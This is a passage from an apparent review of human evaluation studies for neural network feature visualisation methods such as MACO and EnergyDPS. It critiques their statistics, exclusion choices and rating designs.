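| Fourier | 0.26 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 79% |

Both MACO groups did significantly better than the Fourier group and the group without visualisations. This is good evidence that changing the visualisation method can help people predict a network's behaviour, and it is more direct evidence than any measure of plausibility.

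The Fourier group did not differ significantly from the group without images, but the Fourier images may still have helped. The reported comparisons with MACO all had standard errors of 0.13. If the standard error is the same here, the Fourier group's advantage of 0.26 is about two standard errors, which is not enough for significance after correction for several comparisons. An increase from 60% to 66% would also be close to the significant increase from 60% to 68% in the 2021 study. The two studies' results for the older method may therefore be consistent.

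Adding the mask improved MACO's plausibility distance but did not significantly change people's accuracy, which was slightly higher in the group without the mask. A change can therefore make an image score as more natural without making it more useful for prediction.

The study tested only class outputs, which limits what we can conclude from it. A participant who recognised broccoli in the visualisation could choose the copy in which the broccoli was still visible. Recognising the class was less likely to be enough when both squares covered parts of the same object. The word "broccoli" might have helped as much as the visualisation, but no group saw only the class names. Inner units usually have no such name, so MACO's advantage may be smaller for them. There was also no group with photographs, so the study doesn't show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

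Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks and the 2017 method does not. But their chosen analysis assumes that each method gives the same advantage in all three networks, so it estimates an average advantage rather than a separate one for the deepest network. A version that let the advantage differ between networks fitted almost equally well (11,482 against 11,481 on a criterion where lower is better). The ViT was the hardest network to predict overall.

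They also excluded 17 of the 191 people they recruited because those 17 did significantly worse than chance. Some may have misunderstood the instructions, but the images may have consistently misled others, and excluding those people could hide a method's worst failures.

### Asking people what they see

In other studies, people judge the images without predicting what a unit responds to. To evaluate VITAL, Görgün and colleagues asked 58 participants to rate how well visualisations matched words or reference images, and to describe images in their own words. A high rating for the word "shark" shows that people recognise a shark in the image, but not what the shark unit responds to. The comparison with reference images tests resemblance, and VITAL should do well on it because its search copies the statistics of photographs.

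Zhou and colleagues evaluated EnergyDPS using four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, as raters. For each of 100 features of DINOv3, the raters saw sets of four images without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and rated each set's clarity from 1 to 4.

| Measure | EnergyDPS | DiffExplainer | MACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating by the four people | 2.92 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
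| Mean rating by GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.14 | 2.09 |
| Mean rating by Gemini | 3.09 | 1.90 | 2.57 |
| Spread of descriptions | 0.2505 | 0.2643 | 0.2917 |

EnergyDPS clearly leads with all three kinds of rater. The AI models disagreed on the other two methods, which people rated almost equally. It is also unclear here whether the MACO baseline is Fel and colleagues' method.

For the last row, the researchers used CLIP to convert the descriptions to vectors and measured their spread, giving more weight to descriptions with higher ratings. EnergyDPS had the lowest spread, though only slightly lower than DiffExplainer's. Agreement between raters is useful because an explanation that everyone reads differently can't be very clear, but raters can also agree on a wrong description. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with the great white shark prompt, raters would probably have given the most shark-like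 set a high score for clarity and described it in similar words, even though the shark came from the prompt.

The study therefore supports the claim that EnergyDPS produces clearer sets of images, but it does not test whether the images describe the features correctly. The raters' descriptions could be used to test this. New participants could read a description and choose which of two partly covered copies of a photograph activates the feature more, while a control group makes the same choices without the description. A clear but wrong description should not make participants more accurate than the control group.
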